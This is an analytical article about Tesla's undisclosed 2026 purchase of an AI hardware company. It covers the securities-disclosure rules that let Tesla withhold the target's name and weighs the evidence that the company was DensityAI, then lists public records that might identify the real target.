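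Tesla's decision to write Note 14 counts slightly against the view that the agreement was immaterial, since such notes are meant for events that readers need to know about. Tesla may just have been cautious, since an extra sentence is easy to add and protects it from a later complaint that it hid a $2.00 billion commitment. It could also argue that readers needed the price and the conditions but not the company's name.

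Accounting for the deal as an asset acquisition helped Tesla keep the name private after closing. In a material business combination, the buyer must disclose the acquired company's name and the main reasons for the purchase. ASC 805 has no such requirement for an asset acquisition. Tesla could probably have omitted the name even if the deal had been a business combination, by treating it as immaterial, but its auditors would have had more reason to question that.

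If Musk or a Tesla director had a material interest in the target, Tesla would have to disclose that person's name and interest if the deal exceeded $120,000. Companies usually report such deals in the proxy statement they send out before the annual shareholder meeting. Tesla's statement covering 2026 is not due until 2027, so the lack of such a disclosure so far is only weak evidence that no insider had a stake.

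### What Tesla told investors

Tesla's executives did not mention the purchase on the April or July earnings calls, though they had plenty of chances to bring it up. In April, according to the transcript from Equibles, Musk congratulated the chip team on AI5, discussed AI6 and described plans for a research chip factory. Taneja, the finance chief, listed the AI projects that were pushing up costs. In July, when an analyst from Truist asked whether Tesla would buy, design or manufacture the semiconductors for Optimus, Musk talked about circuit boards and power electronics.

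No analyst asked about the deal on either call. They couldn't have in April, because the 10-Q came out after the call. By July the disclosure was three months old, but they asked about robotaxis, a possible merger with SpaceX, capital spending and batteries instead. This is modest evidence that professional investors did not think the deal was very important, though each analyst gets only two questions and may not want to waste one on something Tesla clearly won't discuss.

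Taneja's July remarks suggest a mundane reason for the silence. He explained the items that had moved net income, including a $1 billion gain on the SpaceX stake and a loss of about $100 million on Bitcoin. The hardware company's performance-based awards had added no expense, so he had no reason to list them.

### The argument over disclosure

Electrek accepts that Tesla's secrecy is not illegal but argues that shareholders deserve to know which company Tesla bought and why it is worth so much. It points out that Tesla posts about every small robotaxi expansion on X but will not say where billions of dollars in stock are going.

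Tesla named SpaceX in its accounts, and in July both Taneja and Tesla's general counsel talked about the investment. Electrek's complaint is therefore unfair in treating that investment as an earlier example of the same secrecy. The hardware company is a much clearer case of Tesla withholding information, and the contrast with SpaceX makes the withholding look more deliberate.

With the name, shareholders could have checked what earlier investors had paid for the company, whether its technology had impressed anyone else, and whether it had ties to Tesla's management. They still could not have blocked the purchase. Nasdaq generally requires a shareholder vote when a company makes an acquisition by issuing new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing shares, which for Tesla would be about 751 million. Shareholders' practical options were to sell, complain or vote against directors, and more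 information would have made each easier.

The thresholds also rise with the size of the buyer. A company with $5 billion in assets would have to report a $500 million asset purchase under Item 2.01, while Tesla can spend nearly 29 times as much before it has to report. This makes sense if the aim is to protect each shareholder, since a large company's shareholders each bear a smaller fraction of the cost, but someone could still object that $2 billion is a lot for any board to spend out of public view.

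Secrecy may protect a chip project. Business Insider suggested competitive reasons for the secrecy in April, after Tesla did not respond to its request for comment. Musk partly supported this idea on the April call, when he said rivals study footage of Optimus frame by frame and copy what they can. He saw value in hiding new technology until it is close to production.

Naming the company would reveal less than a video of a robot, but it would lead rivals to published patent applications and conference talks, from which a good chip architect could work out a lot. Recruiters could also use the name to find the company's employees. Withholding it may not protect Tesla much, though, because chip design is a small field, and competitors who wanted to hire the target's engineers may well have known about the sale before Electrek did.

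Competition is a better reason for withholding the company's name than for withholding the other details. Tesla could have disclosed how much of the conditional portion depends on deployment, and the deadline for that deployment, without helping anyone copy a chip. Shareholders could also estimate the likely cost better from those two facts than from the name.

### Dojo and DensityAI

Ganesh Venkataramanan, the head of Tesla's Dojo project, left Tesla in late 2023 (Ludlow and Gurman, 2023, *Tesla's push into supercomputers, potentially worth $500 billion in added market value*). Tesla shut the project down in August 2025 and turned to Nvidia for its training chips. By then Venkataramanan had started DensityAI with two other former Tesla employees, Bill Chang and Ben Floering.

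DensityAI wanted to serve data centres for industries from carmaking to robotics and was in talks to raise hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Tesla Executives Create Data Center Firm DensityAI* (2025). About 20 former Dojo staff joined, and Martin Viecha, Tesla's former head of investor relations, became an adviser, NDTV reported.

People had reason to suspect DensityAI. It fits the description "AI hardware company", and its technology was new enough for a buyer to want proof that it could be deployed. Tesla had closed Dojo but was working on Dojo 3 by April 2026, although Musk spoke only of having "begun to discuss ideas" for it. Buying DensityAI would have brought back former employees to work on it who already knew Tesla's software and training needs.

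The theory that the company was DensityAI never had much direct evidence. Electrek reported in July that "market speculation" centred on DensityAI and that Tesla had confirmed nothing. Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories, promoted the idea in *Tesla's $2B AI Hardware Acquisition*, citing a post on X by Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor-in-chief. Some of the speculation Electrek described may therefore have started with its own editor, and sites repeating the name should not count as separate sources.

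The price was already a reason to doubt that the company was DensityAI. If DensityAI had raised, say, $300 million after the talks in 2025, the unconditional $222 million would not have repaid its investors, who would have had little reason to accept unless the company was in trouble. Its engineers might have hesitated too, because they had seen Tesla cancel Dojo and would have known how easily it could cancel another project before a deployment milestone was met.

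The patent is weak evidence against the theory that Tesla bought DensityAI. US patents commonly take about two years from application to grant, and DensityAI was very young when Tesla recorded a patent among the assets it had acquired. But a startup can pay for faster examination or buy a patent from someone else.

Much better evidence came after the deal closed. Lambert reported in August that Shishuang Sun, the hardware director who left Tesla for DensityAI, lists July 2026 as his starting date there. A day later, DIGITIMES's *Tesla senior chip engineer joins DensityAI as in-house plans face more strain* (2026) gave the same starting month, possibly relying on Lambert's article. If Tesla had owned DensityAI by then, Sun would only have moved within the group. That is possible, since buyers sometimes keep an acquired company's name and transfer staff to it. But Lambert presented the move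 as a loss to a competitor, and his article did not mention the acquisition theory that his site had reported a month earlier.

By late September, DensityAI was in advanced talks to raise hundreds of millions of dollars at a $10 billion valuation, according to The Information's *Startup Founded by ex-Tesla Dojo Leaders Nears $10 Billion Valuation*. A company that Tesla had bought in the spring would not normally be looking for new outside investors in the autumn. The sale price is also hard to believe, because Tesla's headline price was less than a fifth of the $10 billion valuation and the unconditional portion was only about 2% of it. Valuations of AI chip startups can rise very fast, so the owners might have accepted a low price in April, but after selling the company they would not have been raising money for it in September.

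The theory could be true only with an extra assumption, such as that Tesla bought a subsidiary or spin-off of DensityAI, or that it planned to sell part of the startup to outsiders. There is no evidence for either. Someone who gave DensityAI an even chance in July, and thought the later reports were 25 times more likely if the company was independent than if Tesla owned it, should have lowered that chance to about 4% by the end of September. The factor of 25 is a guess and, if anything, too low.

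### Narrowing the field

Nobody appears to have confirmed the target's identity by early December 2026. It was almost certainly not listed on a US stock exchange, because a listed company would have had to announce the sale and normally ask its shareholders to vote on it. Any chip startup that raised money as an independent company after June 2026 is also ruled out, unless Tesla bought only part of it. A startup that stopped updating its website and advertising jobs that spring would be a better candidate, though young chip companies often do this for other reasons.

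Tesla has bought an AI startup quietly before. In 2019 it acquired DeepScale, whose technology it wanted for its Autopilot driving system, according to Reisinger (2019), in *Why Tesla Quietly Acquired DeepScale, a Machine Learning Startup That's 'Squeezing' A.I.* The acquisition became known when DeepScale's chief executive announced online that he had joined Tesla. The hardware company's staff have more reason to stay quiet, because up to $1.73 billion depends on conditions at their new employer. But Sun's own move became public through LinkedIn, and a team of any size will find it hard to keep every profile there vague for years.

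### Records that could name the target

A search for patents that a small chip company recently assigned to Tesla might identify the target. Buyers normally record patent transfers with the US Patent and Trademark Office, because a later buyer who didn't know about an unrecorded transfer can end up owning the patent. But if Tesla bought the company's shares, the company could keep its patents, and there would be no transfer to record.

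Tesla's next annual report should come with a list of subsidiaries, but companies can leave small ones off if together they fall below a significance threshold of roughly 10% of the group. The recorded value of the technology is far below that, so Tesla could probably omit the company. It could also rename the company or merge it into another subsidiary before the report comes out.

Share registrations could reveal more. If Tesla took over the target's existing staff share plan, it would normally register the shares on a Form S-8, and the plan's title usually includes the target's name. If Tesla registered shares so that the former owners could resell them, the prospectus would list the sellers. If a venture fund were on that list, readers could look for the target among the fund's portfolio companies.

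Competition regulators may already know the company's name. In 2026, US law generally required buyers to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department of deals worth more than about $134 million, then wait, usually for 30 days. The unconditional portion of Tesla's deal alone exceeded that threshold. However, deals of that size are exempt if one of the companies is small enough, and a startup with few assets could easily qualify. Any filing would be confidential, but the agencies publish both parties' names when they end the waiting period early.

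State company registers may be more promising. Merging companies file a certificate with the state, and California companies must regularly report their officers and address. A small chip company that starts listing Tesla executives as its officers, or gives its address as 1 Tesla Road in Austin, would be a strong candidate. Someone would still have to check that Tesla bought it between April and June 2026, since Tesla may have bought other small companies without announcing it.
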